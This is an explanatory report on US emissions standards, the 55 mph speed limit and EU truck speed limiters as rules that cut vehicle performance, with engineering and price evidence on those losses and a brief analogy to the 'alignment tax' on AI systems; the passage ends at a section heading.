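# Safety and environmental rules that reduced product performance, and what they suggest for AI

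## Three rules that made vehicles slower or weaker

A performance-reducing rule is a safety or environmental rule whose main drawback for the buyer is that the product does less or works more slowly. For example, a legal cap on the flow of shower heads leaves their price about the same but reduces how much water they deliver. The main drawback of an equipment rule is the cost of a part that the maker must add. A seat belt, for instance, slightly raises the price of a car without reducing its speed or power. Many rules do some of both, so the distinction is one of degree.

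Three vehicle rules from the late twentieth century mostly reduced performance. They are the US emissions standards of the 1970s, the US national speed limit of 55 mph from 1974 to 1995, and the European Union's requirement that trucks and buses carry a speed limiter, which stops the engine from driving the vehicle beyond a set speed. The emissions standards fit this group least well because they also forced carmakers to add expensive parts.

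Each rule made vehicles slower or weaker in a different way. A pollution standard weakened engines as a side effect. The 55 mph limit left cars unchanged but restricted how fast drivers could legally go. The European limiter physically caps a vehicle's speed however hard the driver presses the pedal, though a heavy truck can still exceed the set speed downhill. These differences affect who can recover the lost speed or power. Any driver can break a speed limit, but getting past a limiter requires interfering with the device, and restoring an engine's power while keeping its exhaust clean requires engineering work.

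### Emissions standards, 1970 to 1981

The Clean Air Amendments became law in the U.S. on 31 December 1970. Congress required car emissions of hydrocarbons (largely unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide to fall at least 90 percent below the 1970 legal limits by model year 1975. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by 90 percent by model year 1976. A car had to stay within its limits for five years or 50,000 miles, whichever came first, and a manufacturer that could not comply in time could ask for a one-year suspension.

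In June 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) converted the percentages into limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. These were a tenth of the limits for 1970 cars, which *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004) lists as 4.1 and 34 grams. A car with no emission controls emitted about 8.7 and 87 grams, so the new limits allowed less than a twentieth of that.

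Congress wanted to protect public health, not to limit engine power. But officials knew early on that performance would suffer, and the best record of what they knew is a D.C. Circuit case, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). International Harvester, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler had asked for the one-year suspension, and the EPA's Administrator, William Ruckelshaus, had refused it in May 1972. He accepted that cars with effective controls might offer a narrower range of performance than existing ones, but he read the Act as giving no ground for delay on that basis, because Congress had intended major changes in the kinds of cars on sale. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study whether the limits were feasible, expected losses in fuel economy, acceleration and drivability (how readily and smoothly a car starts, idles and accelerates).

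The appeals judges largely agreed with the EPA on this point. They were inclined to think that the Act was satisfied as long as buyers could generally get new cars, even with fewer models and a narrower choice of engines, and they gave little weight to the "driving preferences of hot rodders". So the loss was deliberate in the weak sense that the people in charge foresaw it and accepted it for the sake of cleaner air, though nobody wanted it.

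International Harvester made light trucks for hauling heavy loads, and the EPA told the company it would have to change what its vehicles could do to meet the strict 1975 limits. A court held that Congress had meant those limits for passenger cars, and it exempted light trucks. The court also worried that buyers who disliked the new cars would keep older, dirtier ones, which might raise total pollution.

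In February 1973 the court sent the suspension back to Ruckelshaus to reconsider, and on 11 April he granted it. His reasoning appears in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). For 1975 he set interim limits of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide, several times looser than the original limits but still about half of what 1974 cars could emit. He set stricter limits for California, 0.9 and 9.0 grams, to force manufacturers to put catalytic converters on every new passenger car sold there, roughly a tenth of national sales. These devices turn pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases, and Ruckelshaus wanted manufacturers to learn how to mass-produce them on a limited scale first. He judged that most models sold elsewhere could comply through engine changes alone.

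The one-year delay grew to several years. The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 93-319* (1974) kept the interim limits for 1976, moved the full limits to 1977, and allowed another one-year suspension. In August 1977 Congress postponed the full limits again. According to the U.S. Code's *Emission standards for new motor vehicles or new motor vehicle engines* (2010), the full hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980 and the full carbon monoxide limit in 1981. The target for nitrogen oxides, originally 0.4 grams in 1976, became 1.0 gram in 1981.

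| Federal limits by model year (grams per mile) | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls (actual emissions) | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| 1970 | 4.1 | 34 | no limit |
| 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1975 as first set (never in force) | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 1975–76 interim | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1977–79 | 1.5 | 15 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

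The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 95-95* (1977) let the EPA waive even the 1981 carbon monoxide limit for particular models in 1981 and 1982, allowing up to 7.0 grams per mile. The agency had to consider "costs, driveability, and fuel economy" when judging whether the necessary technology was available. The 1970 provisions for suspending the standards had not mentioned how a car drove. According to Chen and colleagues, about a third of 1981 and 1982 gasoline cars received a waiver.

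### The 55 mph limit, 1974 to 1995

Before 1974 each American state set its own speed limits, which ranged from 40 to 80 mph, according to HISTORY.com's *President Nixon signs national speed limit into law* (2009). In 1973 Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States over its support for Israel in that year's war. Congress's responses included the *Emergency Highway Energy Conservation Act*, which President Richard Nixon signed on 2 January 1974.

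Congress made the 55 mph limit a condition of federal highway funding, so a state could keep its old limits if it gave up the money. Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to stop approving federal highway projects, after sixty days, in any state that allowed more than 55 mph on any public road.

The speed limit was meant to save fuel. In *Statement on Signing the Emergency Highway Energy Conservation Act*, Nixon cited estimated savings of nearly 200,000 barrels a day. He did not mention road safety, and Congress left it out of the clause that states the limit's purpose. Slower travel was more deliberate than the loss of engine power had been, because officials chose it as the way to save fuel.

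Congress wrote the limit to lapse on 30 June 1975, or sooner if the President declared the shortage over. The embargo ended in March 1974 (Ballotpedia, *Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975*), the same month the sixty days ran out, but the limit stayed for two decades. The Transportation Research Board (TRB) of the US National Academies dates the first relaxation to 1987, when Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural Interstates, the long-distance motorways outside towns. In 1995 Congress repealed the national limit and returned the choice to the states.

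### Speed limiters on European trucks and buses

The European rule began with the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 92/6/EEC* (1992), which bound the member states of what became the European Union. The Council reasoned that heavy trucks and buses need powerful engines to climb slopes, but that on level roads the same engines can push them to excessive speeds, beyond what their brakes and tyres are designed for. A limiter caps their speed on level roads without reducing their power to climb.

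Buses above 10 tonnes were limited to 100 km/h, and goods vehicles above 12 tonnes to 90 km/h. Workshops had to set the limiters on trucks a few km/h lower to allow for error in the mechanism. The caps applied to vehicles registered from 1 January 1994. The Council also required limiters on vehicles registered since the start of 1988, so their owners lost speed they had already paid for. These older vehicles needed a limiter by 1 January 1995, or a year later if they never left their own country. Emergency and military vehicles were exempt, as were vehicles used only for urban public service.

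This rule was meant to make vehicles slower. The Council expected the lower speeds to bring other benefits, including safer roads, lower fuel use and less wear on engines and tyres. It also saw that people could tamper with the limiters in their own vehicles, and wrote that limiters serve no purpose unless they are good enough to rule out fraud.

Ten years later the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2002/85/EC* (2002) extended the same two caps to lighter vehicles. The 90 km/h cap now applied to goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes, and the 100 km/h cap to all buses and minibuses with more than eight passenger seats. New vehicles had to comply from 1 January 2005, though a member state could exempt some of the lighter ones for up to three years if they stayed within its borders. Cars and ordinary vans remained exempt. Transport & Mobility Leuven's *Evaluation study on Speed Limitation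 Devices* (2013), written for the European Commission, treats extending the rule to vans as an open option.

### The capability penalty in AI

A capability penalty is the ability an AI system loses because its developers made it safer. It is also called an alignment tax or safety tax. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the alignment tax more broadly, as any additional cost of making an AI system aligned, which roughly means making it do what people intend. A rule that permitted only non-agentic AI would impose a capability penalty, because buyers would get a product that did less. Non-agentic systems are built to answer or predict, not to pursue goals by acting on their own.

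The researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with such a tax. People can get developers to bear it, by persuading them individually or by coordinating so that whole groups bear it together, or they can reduce it through better technique. The vehicle rules involved both. Each one made a whole class of makers or users bear a loss together, and the emissions standards also pushed engineers to reduce the loss. No AI law has yet held an entire industry to less capable products for ten or twenty years, so evidence of how companies and customers behave under that kind of rule has to come from other technologies.

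In 1973, the D.C. Circuit worried that the government might set a strict emissions standard and then relax it at the last moment for carmakers that had fallen behind. Ford appeared to be ahead of General Motors in emissions control, and with the systems of the day cleaner cars performed worse, so Ford would have been stuck with weaker cars than its rivals. The judges were concerned with relative performance, which is what a product can do compared with rival products, rather than absolute performance, which is what it can do in itself. A rule that binds every company equally lowers absolute performance but may leave relative performance unchanged. AI developers who fear falling behind a less careful competitor are in a position similar to Ford's.

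The evidence on how people responded to the three rules comes from different kinds of records. Engineers tested cars and engines in laboratories. Their results use two units that aren't directly comparable: gross horsepower is the power of a bare engine, and net horsepower is its power with the normal accessories and exhaust fitted. They also tracked the compression ratio, which is the cylinder's largest volume divided by its smallest, because a higher ratio gets more work from the same fuel. Economists used market prices to make hedonic estimates, which are statistical estimates of what buyers pay for each feature of a product. The evidence on the speed limit comes from traffic counts and crash records. The changes to the limit in 1987 and 1995 served as natural experiments because they affected some places or times and not others, so researchers could compare them. Governments and their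 contractors evaluated the truck limiters.

Inspections and court cases document how people got round the rules. Some owners engaged in tampering, which means removing or disabling a required control after sale. Some manufacturers built in defeat devices, which weaken a control outside the official test. Hearings, opinion polls and votes provide evidence about which restrictions lasted. None of these records alone can settle whether a loss is easier to bear when competitors share it, a question that economic models address. Newer experiments measure how much ability AI systems lose from safety training and safeguards.

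## Laboratory tests of what emissions controls cost engines

Carmakers in the early 1970s had to reduce three pollutants that form in different ways, and a change that reduced one could raise another. *Technological Improvements to Automobile Fuel Consumption* (Coon, 1974), a study for the US government, explains how each forms. Hydrocarbons come mostly from a thin layer of fuel and air that stays unburned because the cool cylinder walls keep the flame from reaching it. Carbon monoxide forms when the fuel has too little air to burn completely. Nitrogen oxides form when the burning gas gets very hot, and much of what makes an engine efficient also makes that gas hotter.

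### Why cleaner engines were weaker

Before carmakers fitted catalytic converters, they had to prevent most of the pollution inside the engine, mainly by changing the spark, the fuel mixture, the gas in the cylinder and the compression ratio.

The spark in a gasoline engine fires slightly before the piston reaches the top of its stroke, because the fuel mixture takes time to burn. At any given speed and load, one timing gives the most power. If the spark comes later, more of the burning happens while the piston is moving down, so the gas pushes less on the piston and is hotter when it leaves the cylinder. Engineers delayed the spark to reduce emissions. Leftover hydrocarbons burned up in the hotter exhaust, and the lower peak temperature in the cylinder produced less nitrogen oxide.

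According to Coon, before emissions controls manufacturers set the spark at idle to fire as much as 10 degrees of crankshaft rotation before the piston reached the top of its stroke, and the engine might advance it to 30 degrees in steady cruising. By 1974 most had moved the idle setting to about the top of the stroke. Some cars also had a transmission switch that kept the spark late in first and second gear, so they lost power when the driver was trying to accelerate.

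A lean mixture, which contains more air than the fuel needs, produces less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide and saves fuel. But a slightly lean mixture produces more nitrogen oxide, and lean mixtures burn slowly and are hard to ignite, so the engine may misfire. Lean mixtures also reduce power, because an engine reaches full power on a mixture somewhat richer than the exact balance of air and fuel. Engineers could instead run the engine rich and pump air into the exhaust to burn the excess fuel there. Coon estimated that a car with this arrangement and recirculated exhaust gas would lose 10 to 15 percent of its fuel economy compared with a car without emissions controls.

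Exhaust gas recirculation feeds some burned gas back into the cylinder. This gas can't burn again, so it absorbs heat and lowers the peak temperature, which reduces nitrogen oxides. It also slows the flame and makes the engine fire less evenly, which hurts drivability. Engineers sometimes made the mixture richer so the engine would run more smoothly, which used more fuel.

Carmakers lowered compression ratios because doing so reduced hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides and let engines run on unleaded gasoline. Refiners had long added a lead compound to gasoline to prevent knock, in which the last of the fuel-air mixture explodes all at once and can damage the pistons. But lead ruins the catalyst in a catalytic converter, so cars with converters needed unleaded fuel. Higher compression heats the mixture and makes knock more likely, so high-compression engines needed fuel with a high octane number,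 the measure of resistance to knock. Without lead, gasoline had a lower octane number, and engines needed lower compression to run on it.

In February 1970, ten months before the Clean Air Amendments, General Motors announced that it would design all its 1971 cars to run on 91-octane unleaded gasoline. *Fuel Economy Trends and Catalytic Devices* (Stempel and Martens, 1974) cites the press release. So buyers of GM's 1971 cars lost some power because the company was preparing for rules that Congress had not yet passed.

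Carmakers could recover lost acceleration by fitting a bigger engine, but this used more fuel. At ordinary speeds a big engine runs with its throttle mostly closed, and it wastes energy drawing air past it. Some of the fall in miles per gallon during these years may therefore have come from using bigger engines to make up for lost power.

### How much lower compression costs

The cost of lower compression is the easiest of these losses to calculate. In an ideal engine the fuel burns instantly, no heat escapes through the walls and nothing rubs. The share of the fuel's heat that such an engine turns into work is

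efficiency = 1 − r^(1−γ)

where r is the compression ratio. The symbol γ stands for the heat needed to warm the gas by one degree at constant pressure, divided by the heat needed at constant volume. It is 1.4 for cool air and about 1.3 for a hot mixture of fuel and air. Efficiency rises with r because the burned gas expands further, and so does more work, before it leaves the cylinder.

If a carmaker lowers the compression ratio from 10.5 to 8.5 and γ is 1.3, efficiency falls from 1 − 10.5^(−0.3), or 0.506, to 1 − 8.5^(−0.3), or 0.474. The engine then does about 6 percent less work with the same fuel. With γ at 1.4, the loss is slightly smaller but still rounds to 6 percent.

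Real engines fall well short of this ideal. Coon estimated that heat escaping from the cylinder reduces efficiency by about 6 percent at moderate speeds and loads, and that the time taken by burning and exhaust reduces it by about 5 percent at high power. Friction and the work of drawing in air reduce it further. The formula therefore may not accurately predict what happens when a real engine's compression is lowered.

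General Motors had checked this in the 1940s by changing only the compression ratio of an engine that was essentially an Oldsmobile V8. Peter Kyropoulos, who described the test in a Caltech magazine in about 1952, reported that raising the ratio to 12 increased peak power by about 20 percent. Fuel use per unit of work fell by about the same proportion. In a typical car, going from a ratio of 8 to 12 would improve mileage by about 17 percent, compared with the formula's estimate of about 13 percent.

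Friction may explain part of the difference. It uses up a fairly steady amount of work in each turn of the engine, so a change in the work done in the cylinder makes a larger percentage change in the engine's output. If the same holds at the compression ratios of the 1970s, a 6 percent loss is probably a slight underestimate. The formula becomes inaccurate at much higher ratios. *A New Look at High Compression Engines* (Caris and Nelson, 1959) tested engines at ratios from 9 to 25 and found that efficiency peaked at 17, mainly because the mixture finished burning too late at higher ratios.

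A designer can use higher compression to improve acceleration or fuel economy. Kyropoulos calculated that if the car with a compression ratio of 12 used an axle that turned the engine more slowly, it would accelerate only as well as the car with a ratio of 8 but gain roughly another 10 percent in mileage. A test of fuel economy alone can therefore understate a loss in performance, or overstate a recovery, if acceleration also changes.

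Lower compression made cars use more fuel, but the country's energy loss was smaller than the drivers' because lower-octane gasoline takes less energy to refine. Gumbleton, Niepoth and Currie (1976), in *Effect of Energy and Emission Constraints on Compression Ratio*, tested six cars at compression ratios of 7.4, 8.3 and 9.2 under the 1977 emissions limits. After counting the energy used by refineries, they saw no reason to raise octane to allow higher compression. Cantwell, Kinnear and Russell (1975), in *The Effect of Emission Standards and Gasoline Quality on Fuel Consumption*, calculated that using 96-octane unleaded gasoline would take 2 percent less crude oil than using 91-octane, but refiners might have to invest up to $20 billion to make it.

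### Horsepower that disappeared on paper

Advertised horsepower fell much further than any of these calculations suggest. Much of that fall came from a change in how carmakers measured power.

Until 1971 most American manufacturers advertised gross horsepower, which they measured on a bare engine with ideal spark timing, according to Ate Up With Motor's *Understanding Gross Versus Net Horsepower Ratings*. A California law then required advertisements and brochures for 1972 and later models to give only net horsepower, and manufacturers switched to net ratings nationwide.

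Many manufacturers published both gross and net horsepower for 1971, so the two figures can be compared for the same engine. Chrysler rated that year's Hemi, a high-performance V8, at 425 gross and 350 net horsepower, according to the car news site Carscoops. The 75-horsepower difference came entirely from the method of measurement.

Cadillac's largest engine shows both effects. Cadillac rated it at 400 gross horsepower in 1970 and, after cutting its compression ratio, at 365 in 1971, a real loss of about 9 percent. The 1971 engine's net rating was 235, so a buyer who compared the old gross figure with the new net one would have seen a drop of 165 horsepower, although the gross rating had fallen by only 35. The size of the real loss is uncertain because Cadillac published no net rating for the 1970 engine. Ate Up With Motor guesses that it made 275 to 285 net horsepower, which would put the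 real loss at 40 to 50 net horsepower, or about 15 to 18 percent.

No formula reliably converts one kind of rating into the other. The gap was sometimes only 5 to 10 percent and sometimes more than 25 percent. Manufacturers had inflated some gross ratings to sell cars and understated others to satisfy insurers, racing officials and politicians. Old gross ratings are therefore poor evidence of what the engines could do, although they are good evidence of what companies told buyers.

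Comparisons between net ratings are safer, and they show that power kept falling. According to Ate Up With Motor, the most powerful version of Pontiac's 455-cubic-inch V8 went from 310 net horsepower in 1973 to 200 in 1976. Emissions controls probably don't account for the whole drop, because Pontiac also chose which versions to keep selling, and insurers had begun to charge heavily for powerful cars or refuse to cover them.

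### Fuel economy before and after the converter

Fuel economy is easier to compare across years than advertised power, because engineers could put old and new cars through the same test. They could calculate how much fuel an engine burned from the amounts of carbon compounds in its exhaust, since nearly all of that carbon comes from the fuel. Austin and Hellman's *Passenger Car Fuel Economy* (1973) applied this method to nearly 4,000 tests of cars, from 1957 models to 1975 prototypes.

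Estimates of the loss up to 1974 varied. LaPointe (1973) reported in *Factors Affecting Vehicle Fuel Economy* that a typical 1973 car got 22 percent fewer miles per gallon than a 1967 car on Ford's city and suburban test route. LaPointe attributed 60 percent of that decline, or about 13 percentage points, to emissions controls, and the rest to heavier cars and bigger engines. Cantwell and colleagues combined tests of 50 cars with published data and estimated that the average loss from 1967 to 1974 was 14 percent.

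Coon's figure was lower. Coon assumed that a standard car without controls would have gone 9 percent further on a gallon than the 1973 version, which means that the controls reduced fuel economy by about 8 percent. Coon chose the number after consulting Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and government data, and called it somewhat controversial because testers had used different driving cycles, vehicle weights and accessories.

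Ford's figure could be too high or too low. The company was asking for more time to meet the limits, so it had a reason to emphasise their drawbacks. But if carmakers fitted some of the bigger engines to make up for power lost to emissions controls, LaPointe's division understates the loss the controls caused. Most of this evidence fits a loss of roughly a tenth, but it doesn't support a more precise figure.

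Much of the fuel economy lost to emissions controls came back in a single year, with the 1975 models. Catalytic converters removed hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from the exhaust, so engineers could rely less on settings that made the engine run worse. They could fire the spark earlier again and choose a fuel mixture that gave better economy. Austin and Hellman (1974), in *Fuel Economy of the 1975 Models*, used federal emissions tests to compare 1975 cars with 1974 cars, assuming that buyers chose the same mix of models. Fuel economy rose 13.8 percent, with 11.5 percentage points of that coming from better emissions controls and engine tuning. General Motors, which had about 40 percent of the market, improved by 28 percent, which Austin and Hellman credited to tuning that the converter had made possible.

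Cantwell and colleagues likewise found that in 1975 cars regained about half of the earlier loss. The federal limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide fell by about half that same year. The cars became cleaner and used less fuel, so the earlier penalty had depended heavily on how engineers met the limits.

Some engineers had expected this. DePalma, Haensel and colleagues (1974), in *Energy and Emission Control*, called the new cars of the time "a deliberate choice to lower emissions at the expense of fuel economy". They argued that converters and higher compression together could restore the fuel economy of cars built before the controls. Stempel and Martens, explaining why General Motors chose converters, judged them the best compromise for the mid-1970s. Buyers still had to pay for the converter and use unleaded fuel, and compression stayed low for most of the decade.

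Fuel economy improved again in 1976. In *Passenger Car Fuel Economy Trends Through 1976*, Austin, Michael and Service estimated that the 1976 fleet was 12.8 percent more economical than the 1975 fleet. Better tuning and controls contributed 8.8 points, and a shift in the models people bought contributed 3.1. They projected an average of 17.6 miles per gallon, up from 13.9 in 1974 and the best since at least 1957.

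*Fuel Economy Trends in Passenger Car Fleets* reports the same pattern in records from ordinary use, which provide a check on the laboratory figures in case carmakers had tuned their cars to do well on the official test. In its sample of 20,728 cars from the 1967 to 1977 model years, fuel economy fell appreciably around 1973 and increased from 1975.

Cantwell and colleagues warned that the full limits in the Clean Air Act would stop carmakers from reaching the government's goal of a 40 percent improvement in fuel economy. Congress and the EPA delayed those limits, so the fleet's 27 percent improvement from 1974 to 1976 doesn't show that the warning was wrong.

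### Taking the controls off 18 cars

Comparisons between model years mix the effect of emissions controls with every other change in a car's design. Fleming and Campbell (1977), working with a federal energy laboratory in Bartlesville, Oklahoma, avoided this problem by testing the same cars with and without their controls in *An Investigation of Fuel Economy Potential of Six 1976-Model Vehicles*.

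The engineers tested three cars from each of six high-volume models, ranging from the small Chevrolet Vega to the large Chevrolet Impala. All 18 cars had automatic transmissions, catalytic converters and exhaust gas recirculation, and had covered at least 4,000 miles. The engineers ran them on rollers in a laboratory at 75°F, with gasoline from a single batch. Each car went through the federal city and highway driving cycles, then ran at idle and at steady speeds up to 60 mph.

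First they tested the cars as the manufacturers had sold and tuned them. Then they removed or disabled the emissions controls and looked for the settings that used the least fuel. They did this work on one car of each model. They ran each car at a steady 50 mph with leaner and leaner mixtures, set by changing the carburetor jets, until the engine misfired. For each mixture they moved the spark earlier in steps of five degrees until the engine misfired or fuel economy stopped improving.

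Next they drove the car through the city cycle. If it stumbled while accelerating, they made the mixture richer until the stumbling stopped, and then adjusted the spark again. They gave the other two cars of that model the same settings, and ran each test twice on every car.

| 1976 model | Miles per gallon as sold | Miles per gallon retuned | Gain | Nitrogen oxides as sold (grams per mile) | Nitrogen oxides retuned (grams per mile) |
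|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet Vega | 22.7 | 24.7 | 8.8% | 1.48 | 4.13 |
| Dodge Dart | 21.1 | 22.0 | 4.3% | 2.65 | 8.53 |
| Chevrolet Nova | 18.5 | 21.1 | 14.1% | 2.22 | 3.77 |
| Ford Granada | 17.2 | 18.8 | 9.3% | 2.45 | 11.3 |
| Ford Torino | 15.2 | 16.4 | 7.9% | 2.46 | 5.71 |
| Chevrolet Impala | 14.2 | 15.2 | 7.0% | 2.11 | 7.60 |

Fuel economy rose by 8.6 percent on average, and by 4.3 to 14.1 percent depending on the model. At steady speeds the average gain was 7.9 percent. The figures for single models are less certain than the average, because gains differed a good deal between cars of the same model. The three Torinos, for example, gained 3.8, 5.6 and 14.3 percent.

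The cars saved this fuel but polluted much more. Average nitrogen oxide emissions roughly tripled, to 6.84 grams per mile, and hydrocarbons rose from about 0.8 to 2.1 grams. Carbon monoxide rose only slightly on average, and it fell in the Vegas and Darts because their retuned engines ran leaner than at the manufacturers' settings.

Fleming and Campbell then put the catalytic converter back on one retuned car of each model. Hydrocarbons fell by about two-thirds and carbon monoxide by more than half, which brought all six cars well within the 1976 limits for both. The converter had no statistically significant effect on fuel economy. Nitrogen oxides did not fall, and every car remained above the limit of 3.1 grams per mile.

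So by 1976 most of the remaining fuel penalty seems to have come from controlling nitrogen oxides, which the converters of the time did not remove. But the converters in this test were fairly new, and the law required cars to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles. Fleming and Campbell thought computerised spark control and more carefully adjusted exhaust recirculation could reduce nitrogen oxides with a smaller fuel penalty, but they did not test either.

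Similar tests on cars from the years before and after suggest that the penalty was shrinking. The Bartlesville Energy Research Center's *Investigation of the fuel economy potential of three late-model automobiles* reported fuel economy gains of 11 to 40 percent in 1975 models when engineers ignored emissions. *An Investigation of Fuel Economy Potential of Four 1977-Model Vehicles* (Bechtold and Fleming, 1977) reported an average gain of only 4.1 percent, even though the limit on nitrogen oxides had tightened to 2.0 grams. These tests covered few cars and different models, so they give only a rough idea of how fast the penalty shrank.

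Fleming and Campbell's 8.6 percent leaves out some of what buyers had lost since 1970. The engineers retuned the engines but kept the compression ratio that the manufacturer had chosen for unleaded fuel. For an engine whose ratio had dropped from 10.5 to 8.5, restoring the old ratio might have added about another 7 percent, but would have required higher-octane fuel. Fleming and Campbell also reported only fuel use, not maximum power or acceleration.

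The researchers also didn't ask anyone how the cars felt to drive. They assessed drivability only well enough to tune out stumbling, and they did so in a warm laboratory, so their results are little help in judging how a 1976 car behaved on a cold morning. Peak power is also a poor guide to how a car felt to drive. According to Kyropoulos, a typical car of about 1950 needed only 30 horsepower to hold 60 mph on a level road. Even the weakened V8s of the 1970s had several times that, so their drivers would have noticed the loss mainly when overtaking, joining a fast road or climbing a hill. Some drivers would have cared about the loss much more than others. Tests on rollers can't measure how much they would have paid to avoid it, so economists have to estimate that from what people paid for cars.

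## Car prices and sales: what buyers lost and how carmakers recovered it

Drivers who dislike how a car runs will pay less for it, so car prices partly reflect lost drivability. Bresnahan and Yao (1985) made the first estimate of that loss in *The Nonpecuniary Costs of Automobile Emissions Standards*, where nonpecuniary costs are buyers' losses other than money spent. They studied the standards of 1972 to 1981 and found that, for the first standards of the 1970s, lost drivability cost buyers more than either the pollution equipment or the extra fuel. Later technology improved the cars while making them cleaner, so the newer standards added much less to buyers' costs than people had believed.

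If this is right, anyone who counted only parts and fuel in the early 1970s missed the largest cost of the rules.

### How a price can reveal a worse car

A simple hedonic equation for cars looks like this:

price = a + b × horsepower + c × weight + d × emissions system + everything else

The number b is what buyers pay for one more horsepower when the car is otherwise the same, c is the equivalent for weight, and d is the price difference associated with a particular emissions system. If two cars match on every feature the economist has measured, but the one with cruder emissions controls sells for $150 less, then d is −$150. The economist takes $150 as the value buyers put on the smooth running they gave up.

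It is hard to measure what buyers lost because every new car in a given model year had to meet the same federal limits, leaving no uncontrolled new car for comparison. Comparing prices from one year to the next doesn't isolate the effect of the limits, because inflation and gasoline prices changed too. Economists can instead compare cars that met the same limits in different ways. Bresnahan and Yao used the EPA's list of test cars to record which cars had which emissions technology, according to *Environmental Change and Hedonic Cost Functions for Automobiles* (Berry, Kortum and Pakes, 1996), which later reused the data.

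Estimates of this kind depend on strong assumptions. They assume that buyers know how a car drives before they pay for it, which is plausible for a used car with a reputation but less so for a new model. They also assume that cars with a given emissions system don't differ from others in ways the economist hasn't measured. If the makers of the best-built cars were also the first to adopt a new system, for instance, the effect of their workmanship on price would be wrongly attributed to the system. And a market price reflects what the most reluctant buyer was willing to pay, so it can understate the loss to drivers who cared most about acceleration.

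The early loss may also have been modest in dollars, even though it exceeded the cost of the equipment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks plant managers what they spend to meet emissions standards so that it can separate price increases that reflect better cars from inflation. After removing retail margins and inflation from the bureau's figures, Berry and colleagues calculated a total of $71 per car between 1971 and 1974. That is less than 1 percent of the roughly $8,800 that assembly plants received for a car in those years. A drivability loss of $100 or $200 would have exceeded the $71 but still been small relative to the car's price.

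By contrast, Bresnahan and Yao estimated that fitting catalytic converters in 1975 saved the buyer $310 overall, as cited in *Effect of Emissions Regulation on Vehicle Attributes, Cost, and Price* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004). White, in a 1976 review, had put the saving at $65. Both estimates imply that lower running costs more than paid for the converter, which fits the laboratory finding that fuel economy jumped with the 1975 models.

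Bresnahan and Yao also explained why the first years were so expensive. Carmakers had little time to comply, so they bought tools for stopgap parts and could spread the expense over only a few years of production. Costs fell once they had a design good enough to keep.

### What the factories spent

To study what cars cost to build, Berry and colleagues combined confidential census records from about 20 American assembly plants a year with data on the models each plant built between 1972 and 1982. They estimated how spending on parts and materials, which made up about 85 percent of the plants' costs, depended on a car's horsepower, weight, fuel economy and air conditioning. They then tracked how the cost of building an otherwise identical car changed from year to year.

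They expected the cost to jump in 1975 and 1980, when the emissions limits tightened sharply. In 1975 it was about 2 percent below its 1972 level, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. In 1980 it rose from about 11 percent to about 22 percent above the 1972 level.

Berry and colleagues suggested that the early changes made to meet emissions standards were "crude, but relatively inexpensive" and that their main drawback was lower performance. Later technologies, such as fuel injection, cost more but reduced performance less. In this report's terms, the emissions standards began as performance-reducing rules and became more like equipment rules.

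They could test part of this explanation because different models used different technology in the same year. A simple converter added almost nothing to the estimated cost of a car, while more advanced systems added progressively more. Once they allowed for these differences, the upward trend in costs disappeared. The BLS figures follow the same pattern, rising by $176 in 1975, by $56 over the next four years, and by $632 between 1979 and 1982.

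Berry and colleagues inferred the other part of the explanation, that early buyers got cars that performed worse, but did not measure it. Horsepower and weight are poor indicators of whether a car stumbles on a cold morning. The researchers also called their results preliminary. Still, their cost figures came from factory records, which did not depend on buyers' opinions of the cars, so the agreement with Bresnahan and Yao is some evidence for the explanation.

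### What carmakers charged, and how many cars they sold

Chen and colleagues, working at the University of California, Davis, for the state's air regulator, found very little effect of regulation on new car prices. Their research group had already detected no effect of emissions or safety rules in several decades of car prices, so they concentrated on 1975 and on 1979 to 1981, when the new equipment was most expensive.

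Even then, prices and costs often moved in opposite directions. Between 1979 and 1980, the average price of a subcompact rose by $465 while that of a midsize car fell by more than $2,000, in 2002 dollars. By one sales-weighted measure, the cost of emissions control rose by more than the price of the car in four of the years from 1970 to 1984. By 1981, emissions control equipment cost between $875 and $1,350 per car in 2002 dollars.

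Carmakers seem to have absorbed some of this cost at first. Chen and colleagues cite a model by Crandall and colleagues (1986) in which manufacturers bear the whole cost in the first year and pass about two-thirds of it to buyers in the next. Industry profits did fall steeply in both periods and recover afterwards, although recessions would have had the same effect. Manufacturers could also recover costs without raising the sticker price by making standard equipment a paid option, using cheaper carpet and fabric, or leaving out armrests and vent windows. An emissions rule could therefore make a car worse in ways unrelated to its engine.

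Total sales are even harder to interpret, because an oil shock and a recession accompanied each tightening of the limits. Sales fell by almost a quarter between 1973 and 1975, and in 1980 and 1981 they were a third below their 1978 peak. In May 1980 lenders refused nearly half of all applications for car credit, compared with the usual 10 to 15 percent, and interest on car loans rose to almost 18 percent in 1982. From 1978 carmakers also had to meet federal fuel economy standards, which separately pushed them toward smaller cars.

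Chen and colleagues concluded that the emissions standards had only a minor effect on total sales. They reasoned that emissions equipment accounted for only part of the increase in prices, so it could explain only part of any fall in sales. That reasoning is sensible, but it leaves out people who chose not to buy because the cars were worse.

Over a longer period, the rules did raise car prices, but they were not the main cause of the increase. In a summary of the whole project, Chen and colleagues estimate that all emissions and safety rules cost $2,500 to $4,000 per vehicle, up to a third of the increase in prices since the 1970s. Members of the group favour the lower figure in an Access Magazine article and attribute about $1,000 of it to emissions rules. On that estimate, the rules account for about a fifth of the increase between 1967 and 2001.

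### Do the two studies conflict?

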